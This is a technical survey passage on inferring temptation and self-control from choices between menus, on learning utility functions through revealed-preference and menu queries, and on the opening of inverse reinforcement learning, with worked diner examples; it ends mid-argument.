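The diner in Dean's example has commitment utilities of 4 for salad, 2 for fish and 1 for a burger, and temptation utilities of 0, 1 and 4. The observer has learned the commitment utilities by asking about lotteries, and then finds that the diner is indifferent between the menu {salad, fish} and committing to a lottery with a two-thirds chance of salad and a one-third chance of a burger. That lottery is worth 3, so the menu is too. Fish alone is worth 2, so adding salad raises the menu's value, which in this model means the diner must be resisting the fish. Salad alone is worth 4, so resisting the fish lowers the menu's value by 1, and the temptation utility of fish must be 1 higher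 than that of salad.

This doesn't work for the burger, because the diner gives in to it. The menu {salad, burger} is worth 1, the same as the burger alone, and would still be worth 1 if the craving were ten times as strong. Gul and Pesendorfer's proof gets around this by adding only a small chance of a burger. If the fish on the menu is replaced with a lottery that gives fish three times in four and a burger otherwise, the diner can still resist the lottery, and the menu's value falls from 3 to 2.25. A one-in-four chance of a burger lowers the value by 0.75, so the burger is more tempting than fish by four times that, or 3.

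In general, let a and b be two options where the person resists b in favour of a, and let x be any third option. For a small enough probability δ,

$$v(x) - v(b) = \frac{W(\{a, b\}) - W(\{a,\ (1-\delta)b + \delta x\})}{\delta}$$

Everything on the right is a value of a menu, so the observer can measure it.

Gul and Pesendorfer show that, apart from the exceptions below, choices between menus determine u and v up to a common change of scale and the addition of a constant to each. Someone who observes only orders can't identify u and v, because moving an arbitrary function h from v to u leaves the orders unchanged. Here, that move would change the ranking of single-item menus. For a Strotz agent, who always gives in to temptation, u and v can be rescaled separately because only the order of temptations matters.

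### Preferences that hide part of v

The exceptions are people whose commitment and temptation utilities don't vary independently. If someone would be equally happy to commit to any option, then u is constant, the formula gives every menu the same value, and choices between menus contain no information about v. But this person still orders whatever v ranks highest at the table.

If v is constant or ranks everything as u does, the person never wants commitment. Diner A has u = (2, 3) and v = (0, 0) for salad and burger, but v = (4, 6) would fit A's menu preference equally well. This ambiguity is harmless because A orders the burger with either v.

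The remaining exception is a temptation utility that runs exactly opposite to u. When there are only two dishes, anyone who is tempted away from their plan has such a utility. B has u = (4, 1) and v = (−2, 2), so the burger is more tempting than the salad by 4. Any gap of 3 or more would make B give in and produce the same menu preference, so the observer learns only that the gap is at least 3. D, who has u = (4, 0) and v = (−1, 2), resists the burger, so the observer can measure D's gap of 3 directly. The observer could measure B's gap too if there were a third dish that B could resist, as Dean's diner resists fish.

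### One menu preference, several kinds of dinner

The self-control formula suggests that the person orders whatever maximises u + v, but the four conditions only concern menus. To cover orders, Gul and Pesendorfer add assumptions about how the person ranks pairs of a menu and the item picked from it. For example, removing unpicked options never makes a pair worse. They also assume that the worst option by u tempts nobody. Some of the ranking cannot be tested. If a person's favourite pick from a menu is the salad, no experiment can show whether they would rather have picked the fish or the burger from it.

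Dekel and Lipman proved that assumptions of this kind matter, because a very different person can have the same menu preference. Their *random Strotz* agent always gives in to temptation but does not know in advance how strong it will be. At the table, this agent maximises v + tu, where t is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. When t is near 0, the craving determines the choice. When t is near 1, the plan has almost as much weight as it does for a person with self-control.

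To see why the menu values agree, fix a menu A and let M(t) be the highest value of v + tu on it. If t rises slightly, M(t) rises at a rate equal to the commitment utility of the option the agent is then picking, which can be written u(x_t). (Where the agent switches from one option to another, the two are tied, so M doesn't jump.) Adding up these increases gives

$$\int_0^1 u(x_t)\,dt = M(1) - M(0) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

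The left side is what the random Strotz agent expects to get from the menu, measured by u. The right side is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula.

With D's utilities, the salad scores −1 + 4t at the table and the burger scores 2. The random Strotz agent therefore orders the salad only when t is at least 3/4, which happens a quarter of the time. Salad is worth 4 and the burger 0, so the menu {salad, burger} is worth 1 to this agent, the same as to D. But D orders the salad every time. Both dislike having the burger on the menu, D because resisting it is unpleasant and the random Strotz agent because they will probably eat it.

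There are people in between. Dekel and Lipman split the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces and turn each piece into a person with self-control, facing one of several possible temptations. Applied to D, this gives the following people, all with u = (4, 0):

| Temptation utility (salad, burger) | Value of {salad, burger} | How often they order salad |
|---|---|---|
| Always (−1, 2) | 1 | always |
| (−2, 4) or (2, 4), equally likely | (0 + 2)/2 = 1 | 1/2 |
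| (−3, 6), (1, 6) or (5, 6), equally likely | (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1 | 1/3 |
| Random Strotz agent, v + tu | 1 | 1/4 |

All four rank every menu of these dishes, and of lotteries over them, the same way. The frequency approaches a quarter as the splits become finer.

Dekel and Lipman conclude that a random self-control representation is never unique. If one fits a menu preference, infinitely many do, and they differ in what they predict the person will order. A random Strotz representation is unique, so the menu preference determines u, up to scale, and the probability of each ranking the person might have at the table. The Strotz model gets this precision by assuming that resisting temptation never takes effort. An observer who made that assumption about D would predict that D orders a burger three times in four, when D never orders one.

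### What both stages show together

The disagreement over D's orders also suggests how to settle it. A random Strotz agent who foresees their choices values a menu at exactly the average commitment utility of what they will order from it. They are so indifferent between keeping the menu and committing in advance to a lottery that gives each dish as often as they would have ordered it. D always orders the salad, so D's lottery is the salad itself, which D values at 3 more than the menu. The difference is the utility D loses by exercising self-control, which neither D's orders nor D's menu choices could establish alone.

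Dekel and Lipman prove a general version. Suppose a random Strotz agent and a person with random self-control rank single-item menus alike and choose with the same frequencies from every menu. Then the person with self-control wants to commit whenever the Strotz agent does. If the person faces any temptation, they also want to commit in some cases where the Strotz agent does not, so the two cannot match at both stages. The observer has to compare people with the same ranking of single-item menus because, as the last section showed, second-stage choices are consistent with almost any u.

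### When people misjudge what they will do

Everything said about D so far assumes that D knows what D will order. Lipman and Pesendorfer's sophistication axiom rests on the same assumption. It states that adding an option can improve a menu only if the person will pick that option. If second-stage choice follows one fixed ranking, adding this axiom to Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions is usually enough to show that the person either maximises u + v at the table or always gives in. The exception is a person for whom no extra option ever improves a menu, because the axiom then places no restriction on what they pick. B is such a person when salad and burger are the only dishes.

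Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020), in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, use a stricter condition that works in both directions. Suppose a person would rather commit to p than to q. They are sophisticated if they pick p from {p, q} exactly when they prefer {p, q} to {q}. They are naive if they always foresee it when they will pick p, but may also expect to pick p and then pick q. (The definition counts sophisticated people as a limiting case of naive ones.)

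Their model has separate utilities for the temptation a person expects, v̂, and the temptation they will feel, v:

$$W(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + \hat{v}(x)] - \max_{y \in A} \hat{v}(y), \qquad \text{pick the } x \text{ in } A \text{ that maximises } u(x) + v(x)$$

Suppose someone has D's commitment utility of (4, 0) and expects D's temptation of (−1, 2), but will really feel (−1, 5). Their menu preference is identical to D's, and they too expect to order the salad. At the table, the salad scores 3 and the burger scores 5, so they order the burger. The method for measuring v recovers the expected temptation of (−1, 2), which they never feel. Menu choices identify u and v̂, but v̂ is a belief about later choices, and only the orders show whether it is right.

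Ahn and colleagues show that, outside some extreme cases, a person is naive exactly when the utility they expect to act on, u + v̂, is equivalent to a weighted average of u and the utility they will act on, u + v. This condition leaves out other kinds of mistakes, such as expecting sweets to be tempting and then falling for salty snacks. Eagerness to restrict one's options also does not prove self-knowledge. In one of their examples, two people have the same u and v and order the same things, but the naive one has a greater preference for commitment, in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense, than the sophisticated one, because the naive one expects more options to be tempting and wrongly expects to resist them.

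*Anticipating preference reversals* (Le Yaouanq, 2015) compares the two stages to measure how accurately people predict their own choices. A person chooses between the menu {salad, burger} and a lottery that gives them the salad with probability κ and the burger otherwise. For a random Strotz agent, the κ that makes them indifferent is how often they expect to order the salad from the menu. They are naive if this κ is higher than how often they actually order it, and pessimistic if it is lower.

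In Le Yaouanq's experiment, participants could earn a prize each day for ten days by remembering to log in to a website. Beforehand, they revealed what fixed chance of the prize they would accept instead. Le Yaouanq compared this with their actual logins and classified 56% of them as naive, 29% as sophisticated and 15% as pessimistic.

Memory was a careful choice of subject because the method can misread people in at least two ways. The first is illustrated by D, who is indifferent when κ is 1/4 and then orders the salad every time. D has foreseen everything correctly but dislikes resisting burgers, and so looks severely pessimistic. Le Yaouanq shows that self-control costs can make people look pessimistic in this way but cannot make them look naive.

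However, a hidden wish for flexibility can make a person who forecasts their own behavior correctly look naive. Suppose a person is well on 80% of days, when going to the gym is worth 5 to them, and ill on the rest, when going is worth −5. Staying home is always worth 0. They correctly expect to go on half of their healthy days and never when ill, so they will go 40% of the time. Keeping the choice open is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 2, while committing to go every day is worth 4 − 1 = 3. They are therefore indifferent between keeping the choice open and a lottery that commits them to the gym with probability 2/3 and to staying home otherwise. An observer who mistook that 67% for the person's forecast would call them naive because they go only 40% of the time, which is what they expected.

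An observer who can see when the person is ill can repeat the measurement separately for healthy and ill days. In *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, Stovall (2013) handles uncertainty about what is best by adding an earlier stage at which the person chooses between sets of menus. Asking again nearer the time helps if the person has learned what is best for them but has not yet been tempted. It does not help if both happen at the same moment, as when a dish looks so good that even their morning self would have made an exception.

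*Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Ahn, Iijima and colleagues, 2019) defines sophistication as indifference between keeping a menu and committing to one's actual distribution of choices. D fails that test too, which is why the test in the 2020 paper is instead based on the effect of adding one option to a menu. But the 2020 paper covers only people who choose the same thing every time, and argues that no definition can satisfactorily handle both self-control costs and random choice. Someone who orders the salad most days, and would pay to have the burger removed, could be paying to avoid the effort of resisting it, the days they give in, or both. Their menu preference doesn't separate the two, as the table of D's equivalents showed.

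### Other reasons to want a shorter menu

People may also want fewer options for reasons unrelated to craving, such as regret. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe a model by Todd Sarver in which an option that a person ranks below the others can make a menu worse, because the person may later wish they had taken it. Unlike B, a person in that model does not choose against their own commitment ranking. But D could easily be such a person, since D orders the salad and still dislikes having the burger on the menu.

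A useful test is to combine two dishes that the diner likes equally when committed to either. Set Betweenness requires the combined menu to be as good as each dish alone. If the diner likes it less, the self-control model can't explain why, but regret could. Random cravings could too, as the chocolate and crisps showed. Regret should also weaken if the diner will never find out what the other dish was like, but there is no obvious reason why a craving would.

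Another possible motive is to avoid the effort of deciding. Le Yaouanq cites work in which people avoid choices for this reason, but also contrary evidence that people value making a decision themselves. Adding a second salad much like the first should bother someone who dislikes deciding, but in the self-control model it makes no difference if the new salad is no better and no more tempting. How long people take to order would also be useful evidence, though none of these models use it. A third motive is to look good. Le Yaouanq mentions a field experiment by Exley and Naecker in which people wanted commitment more when they chose in public, so the preferences people state between menus may depend on who hears them.

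Self-deception usually leads people to prefer longer menus, as with the version of B who liked having salad available but always ordered the burger. Under Ahn and colleagues' definition, a person who behaves this way is naive. Repeated choices might help distinguish self-deception from a mistaken prediction. A diner who has misjudged their appetite should notice after ordering the burger enough times, but one who enjoys believing they will order salad has a reason not to notice.

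In the self-deception formula, κ is the weight on the best item on the menu (not Le Yaouanq's probability). If κ is negative, the formula describes someone who feels guilty about good options they fail to take. With κ = −1/2, diner B values {salad} at 2, {burger} at 0.5 and the menu with both at −1. B would then rather commit to the burger than have both options, so someone who saw only that choice might conclude that the salad was the temptation.

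### When orders supply the missing piece

Cheung and Wang's own model concerns people who expect others to judge their decisions in hindsight. Their example is a physician whose patients are equally likely to be of two types:

| Treatment | Value for type 1 | Value for type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

Before choosing a treatment, the physician gets a report that is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The chance that the patient is type 1 is 60% after a favourable report and 40% after an unfavourable one. After the physician chooses, everyone learns the patient's type. The physician then incurs a loss of K times the gap between the treatment given and the best one for that patient.

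If only the established and standard treatments are available, the physician picks the established one after a favourable report and the standard one otherwise. The expected medical value is 6, but it would be 8 with perfect hindsight, so the menu is worth 6 − 2K. Adding the experimental treatment raises the expected medical value to 6.5 and the hindsight value to 10, so the larger menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5K. When K is above 1/3, the physician prefers to leave the experimental treatment out, even though including it would help patients on average.

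Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation cannot explain the physician's menu choices, though an observer of those choices might suspect that the experimental treatment tempts the physician. The model requires Set Betweenness, under which a combined menu's value cannot fall below the values of both its parts. The experimental treatment alone is worth 5.75. If K is 1/2, the two older treatments together are worth 5, but all three are worth only 4.75. The full menu is worth less than either part for every K above 1/3.

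An observer of prescriptions could not detect the fear of scrutiny either. The hindsight benchmark is the same whichever treatment the physician picks, so the best pick at each report does not depend on K. The menu preference doesn't determine K either, because better information can offset a higher K. Compare the physician with K = 1/2 to a colleague with K = 1 who learns the patient's type for certain in a quarter of cases and otherwise gets the same report. The colleague's expected medical value from the two older treatments is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 8 = 6.5. Subtracting the cost of scrutiny leaves 6.5 − (8 − 6.5) = 5, the same as the physician's value, and the two agree on every other menu as well.

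The two physicians do not always prescribe the same treatment. When the menu contains the experimental treatment and a safe one worth 8 for both types of patient, the first physician always picks the safe treatment, because even after a favourable report the experimental one has an expected value of only 7.4. The colleague picks the experimental treatment whenever they know the patient is of type 1, which happens one time in eight. Cheung and Wang prove that, in general, choice frequencies from menus reveal what the physician knows and, combined with the menu preference, determine K. The menu preference alone identifies only a lower limit, the least informed and least scrutinised physician who fits it.

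Combining the stages in this way assumes that people's choices from a menu don't depend on how they came to have it. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2022) gives a reason to doubt this. In its example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game, and there is a snowstorm on the day of the game. The game is worth 180 to him and driving through the storm costs 200, so he should stay home. But if he persuades himself that the game is worth 300, buying the ticket no longer looks like a mistake. In the model, he goes if the weight he puts on justifying his past choices is more than one sixth. If he had been given the ticket and had lost $100 some other way, he would have stayed home.

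A diner who turned down a steakhouse for a salad bar might order salad partly to justify that choice. An observer could test this by randomly assigning some diners to the salad bar and comparing their orders with those of diners who chose to go there.

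## Learning algorithms that ask a person to choose

A learning algorithm can choose which options to offer a person, see what they pick, and use the answer to decide what to offer next. It doesn't have to wait for a useful menu to come up, as an observer of lunch orders does. Computer scientists have worked out how many such questions it takes to learn a utility function, and for some kinds of utility the number is small.

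### Learning a utility function from purchases

Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, study a market with one divisible unit of each of d goods. In each *revealed-preference query*, the learner sets a price for each good and a budget for the buyer, then sees which bundle the buyer purchases. The buyer chooses the affordable bundle with the highest utility, or the cheapest of these if several tie. The learner succeeds if it outputs the buyer's exact utility function after a limited number of queries. In the terms used so far, the set of affordable bundles is a menu and the purchase is a second-stage choice.

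Take linear utility, where a bundle with amounts x₁, …, x_d is worth

$$U(x) = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_dx_d$$

Multiplying every value a by the same positive number doesn't change what the buyer purchases, so the values can be scaled to add up to 1. Balcan and her co-authors also assume that each value is a fraction that fits into n bits. Their algorithm uses the fact that the buyer spends money first on the good with the most value per unit of price, then on the next best, until the budget runs out.

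1. Set every price to 1 and the budget to d, which is enough to buy everything. The buyer leaves out exactly the goods that are worth nothing to them.
2. Use one of the remaining goods as a yardstick, with a price of 1. Pick a second good j and make all the others far too expensive. Set the budget so low that the buyer can afford only one unit of the cheaper of the two.
3. Post a price for good j. If the buyer buys j, it is worth at least that many units of the yardstick, so raise the price. If the buyer buys the yardstick, lower it. Each answer halves the range in which the ratio of the two values can lie.
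4. Stop when only one fraction of the permitted length fits in the range, which takes a number of questions proportional to n. Then do the same for the next good.

The total is O(nd) queries, meaning at most a constant times n times d. For example, suppose a portion of salad is worth 2 to the buyer and costs 1, and a burger is worth 3. The buyer chooses the salad when the burger costs 2 and the burger when it costs 1, and the search closes in on a burger price of 1.5.

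Other kinds of utility can be learned with even fewer queries. If goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, a single purchase reveals the proportions. Learning from so few queries depends on knowing the form of the utility function in advance. Balcan and colleagues cite a result by Beigman and Vohra that no finite number of random examples is enough if the learner knows only that the buyer likes more of everything and has concave utility.

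A learner with random examples can't choose the prices. It sees purchases at prices and budgets drawn from some unknown source, and has to predict purchases at new ones from the same source. For linear utility, the number of examples it needs in order to be wrong at most a fraction ε of the time, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

$$O\left(\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

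and no method can do much better. Halving the error rate therefore takes roughly twice as many examples. A learner that sets the prices halves its uncertainty about a ratio with a single question, and what it learns holds at every price.

### What the learner knows about a tempted buyer

Suppose the buyer is either diner A, who has no temptation, or diner B, who wishes the burger were not on the menu. Both have a choice utility w of 2 for salad and 3 for a burger. If their utilities are linear in portion size and eating nothing is worth 0, both buy whatever maximises w, and the algorithm outputs the same values for each diner, 0.4 for salad and 0.6 for a burger.

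For A these are the right commitment utilities, but for B they should be 0.8 and 0.2. The learner has still fully met its guarantee, because it has recovered w exactly and will correctly predict what B buys at any prices and with any budget. For random examples, Balcan and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the predicted bundle has the same utility as the one bought. They measure this with the utility that generated the purchases, which for B is also w.

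They allow for an agent who may "sometimes behave irrationally and deviate from his actual preferences". The learner then has to predict nearly as well as the best linear function. But B's purchases always fit a linear function. Someone who gave in to temptation nine days out of ten might be even worse off, because the best-fitting function would favour burgers and the days they kept to their plan would count as errors.

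### Why better questions do not help

One might hope that a learner could catch B out by choosing its questions cleverly. A short proof shows that it can't.

Suppose two people have the same choice function and break ties in the same way. The learner starts with no data, so it must offer both the same first menu, and they pick the same option. Each later menu depends only on the earlier menus and answers, so both people keep getting the same menus and picking the same options. After any number of queries, their records are identical, so the learner produces the same output for both.

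If the learner uses random numbers, the argument applies to each sequence of numbers it might draw. So it answers "A" with the same probability, r, whether it is questioning A or B. It is right about A with probability r and about B with probability 1 − r, and these can't both exceed 1/2.

The proof assumes only that the two people make the same choices, so it holds however temptation works. When temptation does affect the pattern of choices, as with the dieter who switched dishes when a large dessert was added to the menu, adaptive questions can help the learner find the revealing menus sooner.

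### What finite data can recover

Several papers prove that a preference can be learned from a limited number of answers. Each proof assumes something about the person, and whether the result is useful for B depends on that assumption.

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) considers an experimenter who asks a person to choose between more and more pairs of options. It shows that rankings that fit the answers so far converge to a single ranking if three conditions hold. First, the pairs must eventually cover every region of the set of options. Second, the person's preference must be *locally strict*, which means that if x is at least as good as y, there are options very close to x and y of which the first is strictly better. This rules out large regions of indifference. Third, the experimenter must consider a class of preferences that contains its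 own limits. Without this last condition, rankings that fit every answer can converge to complete indifference.

People may also make mistakes, as long as they are more likely to choose the option they prefer than the other one. The experimenter then picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. Random questions can be a slow way to learn, though. For lotteries over three prizes, with an error rate bounded below one half, the number of questions that Chambers and colleagues can guarantee to be enough grows with the 16th power of the precision. (This is an upper bound, and the true number may be much smaller.)

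Their results also apply to choices between menus, but the menu result doesn't seem to fit B. It assumes that a person strictly prefers one menu to another whenever every possible standard agent would. For the menus they consider, this effectively means that people prefer larger menus. The assumption suits the people Kreps describes, who want flexibility, but it excludes anyone who would prefer a menu without the burger.

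The exclusion can be avoided with a derivation that is not in the paper. Chambers and colleagues also give a more general condition, which requires a compact set of continuous utility functions (roughly, a bounded set that contains its own limits), each with a locally strict preference. The self-control model satisfies this condition if u is not constant and is scaled to a fixed size, and if the learner knows some upper limit on the size of v. Local strictness holds because a slightly better menu can always be found by shifting every lottery on a menu by the same small amount towards prizes with higher u. This changes the maximum of u + v and the maximum of v, but the effects of v cancel, so the menu's value rises by exactly the gain in u. Finitely many choices between menus can therefore approximate B's menu preference to any desired accuracy.

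Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how much we learn when a consumer passes a test of consistency. With ten purchases we may learn very little, because an inconsistent consumer can pass by luck. They calculate how many purchases would expose, with high probability, a consumer whose behaviour is at least a given distance from that of any utility maximiser. The calculation requires a known limit on how quickly demand can change with prices. Demand must not jump, which excludes buyers with linear utility who switch from burgers to salad all at once. More data would not expose temptation, because B's purchases pass every test that A's pass.

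*Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) studies people who choose between plans that pay different amounts in different periods. In the standard model, a payment t periods away counts for δᵗ times its size. A learning algorithm can estimate δ by asking a person to choose between a fixed payment in one period and a varying payment in another, searching for the amount that makes the person indifferent. Estimating δ to a precision of ε takes a number of questions proportional to log(1/ε), regardless of the number of periods.

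With random examples, the difficulty of learning depends on the *VC dimension*, the largest number of yes-or-no questions for which every combination of answers matches some preference in the class. For plans with 1,025 periods, the VC dimension is at least 1,024 if the class contains every preference that gives later payments less weight. If the class contains only the preferences with weights of the form δᵗ, the VC dimension is between 10 and 13, by Chase and Prasad's argument.

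They also cover a model of impatience in which the value of every payment after the first period is multiplied by an extra factor β, less than 1. A learner can recover β from a person's choices, but can't tell whether the person regards it as their considered view of the future or as the pull of money now, because they would choose the same plans either way.

*Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (Kumar, 2026) gives the most exact account of what menus can reveal. Kumar considers a planner who wants to learn one fact about a person's ranking and nothing else, perhaps for privacy. Suppose a survey covers several products and the option of buying none. The planner can learn a respondent's favourite acceptable product from a single menu with everything on it, and the set of acceptable products by offering each one against buying nothing. But if there are three or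 more products, no collection of menus reveals the best two acceptable ones and nothing else. Whenever a classification of rankings can be learned exactly, Kumar constructs the unique smallest set of menus that reveals it.

People pick from these menus, and the theory assumes they always do so according to one fixed ranking. A and B rank dishes the same way at the table, so they fall into the same class however the planner defines the classes. That ranking does not include whether someone wants burgers taken off the menu.

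Whether a person resists temptation is a fact about how they rank menus, though, and Kumar's theorem applies to any finite set of three or more alternatives, which could themselves be menus. Suppose the menus are {salad}, {salad, burger} and {burger}, and the person is not indifferent between any two of them. A choice between {salad} and {salad, burger} reveals only whether the person wants commitment. But the planner can't learn whether someone has the resister's ranking, {salad} ≻ {salad, burger} ≻ {burger}, without learning something else too. To distinguish it from {salad} ≻ {burger} ≻ {salad, burger}, the planner has to ask about the last two menus, and that question also distinguishes between the two rankings that put {salad} last.

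### A protocol with menu queries

The impossibility proof covers only questions about final options. A learner can avoid it with a *menu query*, which asks the person to choose between menus. The protocol below is derived from Gul and Pesendorfer's formula and does not appear in any of the papers above. It assumes the person fits the self-control model, answers truthfully before temptation sets in, and believes the learner will enforce commitments.

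Choices between menus of a single dish reveal u, so they come first. Diner D, who orders salad but dislikes having to resist the burger, prefers {salad} to {burger}. The scale of u is arbitrary, so we can again set the salad at 4 and the burger at 0. Lotteries between the two then place any other dish on this scale.

The learner next asks whether D prefers {salad} to {salad, burger}. Someone who doesn't mind having the burger on the menu is not tempted by it, and the learner can stop. D does mind, so the learner searches for a lottery between {salad} and {burger} that D finds exactly as good as {salad, burger}. In this lottery, chance alone decides which dish D gets. D prefers the lottery when the chance of salad is 1/2, prefers the two-dish menu when it is 1/8, and finds them equally good at 1/4, where the search ends. Ten questions are enough to find this chance to within a thousandth.

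The long menu is therefore worth 1/4 × 4 = 1 to D, while the salad alone is worth 4. If D chooses from the long menu several times and always orders the salad, the difference of 3 must be the value D loses by resisting the burger. So the burger is more tempting than the salad by 3.

The learner needs to see the orders because a random Strotz agent, who never resists, can give the same answers about menus. More generally, let G be the difference in commitment utility between salad and burger, q the chance of salad in the equivalent lottery, and f the share of occasions on which the person orders salad. Then

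$$\text{average self-control cost} = (f - q)\,G$$

because what the person eats is worth fG more than a burger on average, while the menu is worth only qG more. For D this is (1 − 1/4) × 4 = 3. A random Strotz agent with D's menu preference orders salad a quarter of the time, which gives a cost of 0, and someone in between who orders it half the time has a cost of 1. A negative number would mean that one of the assumptions is false, for instance because the person overestimated their willpower.

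The protocol is less informative about B, whose commitment utilities are 4 for salad and 1 for a burger. Because B gives in, q is 0, which shows only that the temptation gap is at least 3. Offering B a lottery between the burger and salad does not help, because a half chance of a burger, for example, halves both the temptation and B's reason to resist it.

As with Dean's diner, a third dish that B can resist makes the gap measurable. Suppose fish has a commitment utility of 2 and a temptation utility of −1 for B, compared with −2 for salad and 2 for a burger. The learner finds these equivalent lotteries:

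| Menu | B orders | Equivalent chance of salad | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {salad, burger} | burger | 0 | 1 |
| {salad, fish} | salad | 2/3 | 3 |
| {salad, a 2/3 chance of fish and 1/3 of burger} | salad | 1/3 | 2 |

Resisting the fish lowers B's utility by 1, and replacing a third of the fish with burger increases that loss to 2. The burger is therefore more tempting than the fish by 3 and more tempting than the salad by 4.

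This works only while B resists the mixture. If the chance of a burger rose above one half, B would give in, and further increases would lower the menu's value at a third of the previous rate. To check that B is resisting, the learner can try a smaller chance and see whether the loss shrinks in proportion. But the chance shouldn't be too small, because the learner has to divide the loss by it. With a 1% chance, any error in measuring the loss is multiplied by 100.

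If no such third dish exists, the learner has only the lower bound. That is enough to decide whether to take the burger off B's menu, because the menu is worth 1 with it and 4 without it, however large the gap is.

### Getting truthful answers

All these methods rely on people answering honestly. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, point out that adapting questions to earlier answers gives people a reason to answer dishonestly. Economists pay experimental subjects according to their answers, and a subject who understands the procedure can misreport a preference to get better offers later.

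One of their examples resembles the market of Balcan and colleagues. Bob has $1 to spend on two claims, each of which pays out in a different state of the world, and he thinks the second state has a 70% chance. Both claims cost $1 at first. If he honestly buys the second claim, the experimenter raises its price to $1.33 in the next round to find out how strongly he believes in that state. If he buys the first claim, the experimenter lowers the price of the second to $0.67. The experimenter pays out one of the two rounds at random. Bob earns about 61 cents on average if he is honest and about 68 cents if he misleads the experimenter.

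The same thing can happen with menu queries. Suppose the learner asks D two questions and will carry out one of the answers at random. It first offers a choice between the long menu, worth 1, and a lottery with a 1/2 chance of salad, worth 2. If D honestly takes the lottery, the next lottery has a 1/4 chance of salad and is worth 1, for an average of 1.5. If D pretends to prefer the long menu, the next lottery has a 3/4 chance of salad and is worth 3, for an average of 2. D does better by lying, and the learner will then underestimate the temptation gap, placing it between 1 and 2 when it is 3.

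For experiments that offer sure amounts of money against a lottery, Echenique and Prasad keep the quick search but base the payment only on the final answer. If that answer indicates that the person would accept an amount x, they receive x with a probability that falls as x rises, and otherwise they receive the lottery. People still exaggerate, but only by about one step, and the experimenter can correct for it. However, the probability has to fall steeply. With 100 possible amounts, Echenique and Prasad's condition implies that each step up divides the probability by at least 200, so people would almost always receive the lottery and would have little reason to answer carefully.

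A simpler remedy is to fix the list of questions in advance. D compares the long menu with every lottery on the list, and the learner draws one row at random and carries out D's choice in that row. D's answers can't change the later offers, so in each row D can do no better than choose what they prefer. A precision of one thousandth takes about a thousand rows, compared with ten questions in a search, but D can fill in the whole list by naming the row at which they would switch.

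To carry out a row, the learner must enforce it. If D can walk to the burger restaurant next door, D's menu isn't really {salad}, and D's answer reveals little about what commitment is worth. The learner must also sometimes give D the long menu, because the protocol depends on seeing what D orders from it. If the learner never carries out any answer, B can claim to want the salad-only menu just because it sounds better.

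Strategic behaviour can also help the learner. Suppose A and B know that whatever they order today will be served to them again tomorrow, with no choice, that only today's dish tempts them, and that the values of the two days add up. Ordering the burger is worth 3 + 3 = 6 to A, and ordering the salad is worth 2 + 2 = 4, so A orders the burger. For B, the burger is worth 3 today and 1 tomorrow, for a total of 4, while the salad is worth 2 today and 4 tomorrow, for a total of 6, so B orders the salad.

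This single order distinguishes two diners whom no number of ordinary queries could tell apart. It does not contradict the proof, because each diner is now also choosing tomorrow's menu, either {salad} or {burger}. The order therefore serves as a menu query, but only if the diner knows how the learner will use it.

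## Inferring goals from behaviour over time

A and B ordered differently once they knew that today's order would also fix tomorrow's lunch. People often make choices that affect their later options, such as joining a gym or buying only enough crisps for one evening. A long record of a person's behaviour therefore contains choices between menus as well as choices from them, and an observer might hope to learn what the person wants from that record without asking about menus.

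Computer scientists call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, and economists do something very similar with *dynamic discrete choice* models.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning describes a person's situation at each moment as a *state*, such as standing at the front desk of a gym. In each state the person can take certain *actions*, and each action leads to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. A *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each state. A *policy* π is a rule for how the person acts in every state, much as a choice function is a rule for what they pick from every menu. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the policy to search for the reward function, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for the policy that earns the most under a given reward function.

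Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that engineers want to infer goals from behaviour because nobody knows how to write the right reward function for a robot that cleans tables, but anyone can record people cleaning tables. In the largest published application they know of, a team learned drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

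To work backwards from a policy, the learner needs a *behavioural model*, which is an assumption about how people get from their rewards to their actions. The simplest is that they maximise total reward, with later rewards discounted. A popular alternative allows for mistakes. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward a person can expect if they take action a in state s and act optimally afterwards. The probability that they take action a is then

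$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{c\,Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{c\,Q(s,b)}}$$

where c measures how reliably they pick the better action. With two actions and c = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used for chatbots, applied to whole futures instead of single answers.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a learner that doesn't know the behavioural model and tries to infer it along with the reward. They call any rule that turns reward functions into policies a *planner*. The planner p contains all of a person's rationality and biases, and a pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. To give the learner the best possible chance, they assume it knows the whole policy and exactly how the environment works.

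Even then, every reward function fits the policy. For any policy π and any reward function R, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is. Then p(R) = π. A diner with this planner would order the burger whether they loved burgers or hated them.

The learner could do a lot of harm by acting on the wrong reward function. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the total reward it earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Everitt and others, which applies to a learner that has to choose its own policy ρ without knowing R:

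$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\rho, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\rho',\,R}\ \text{Reg}(\rho', R)$$

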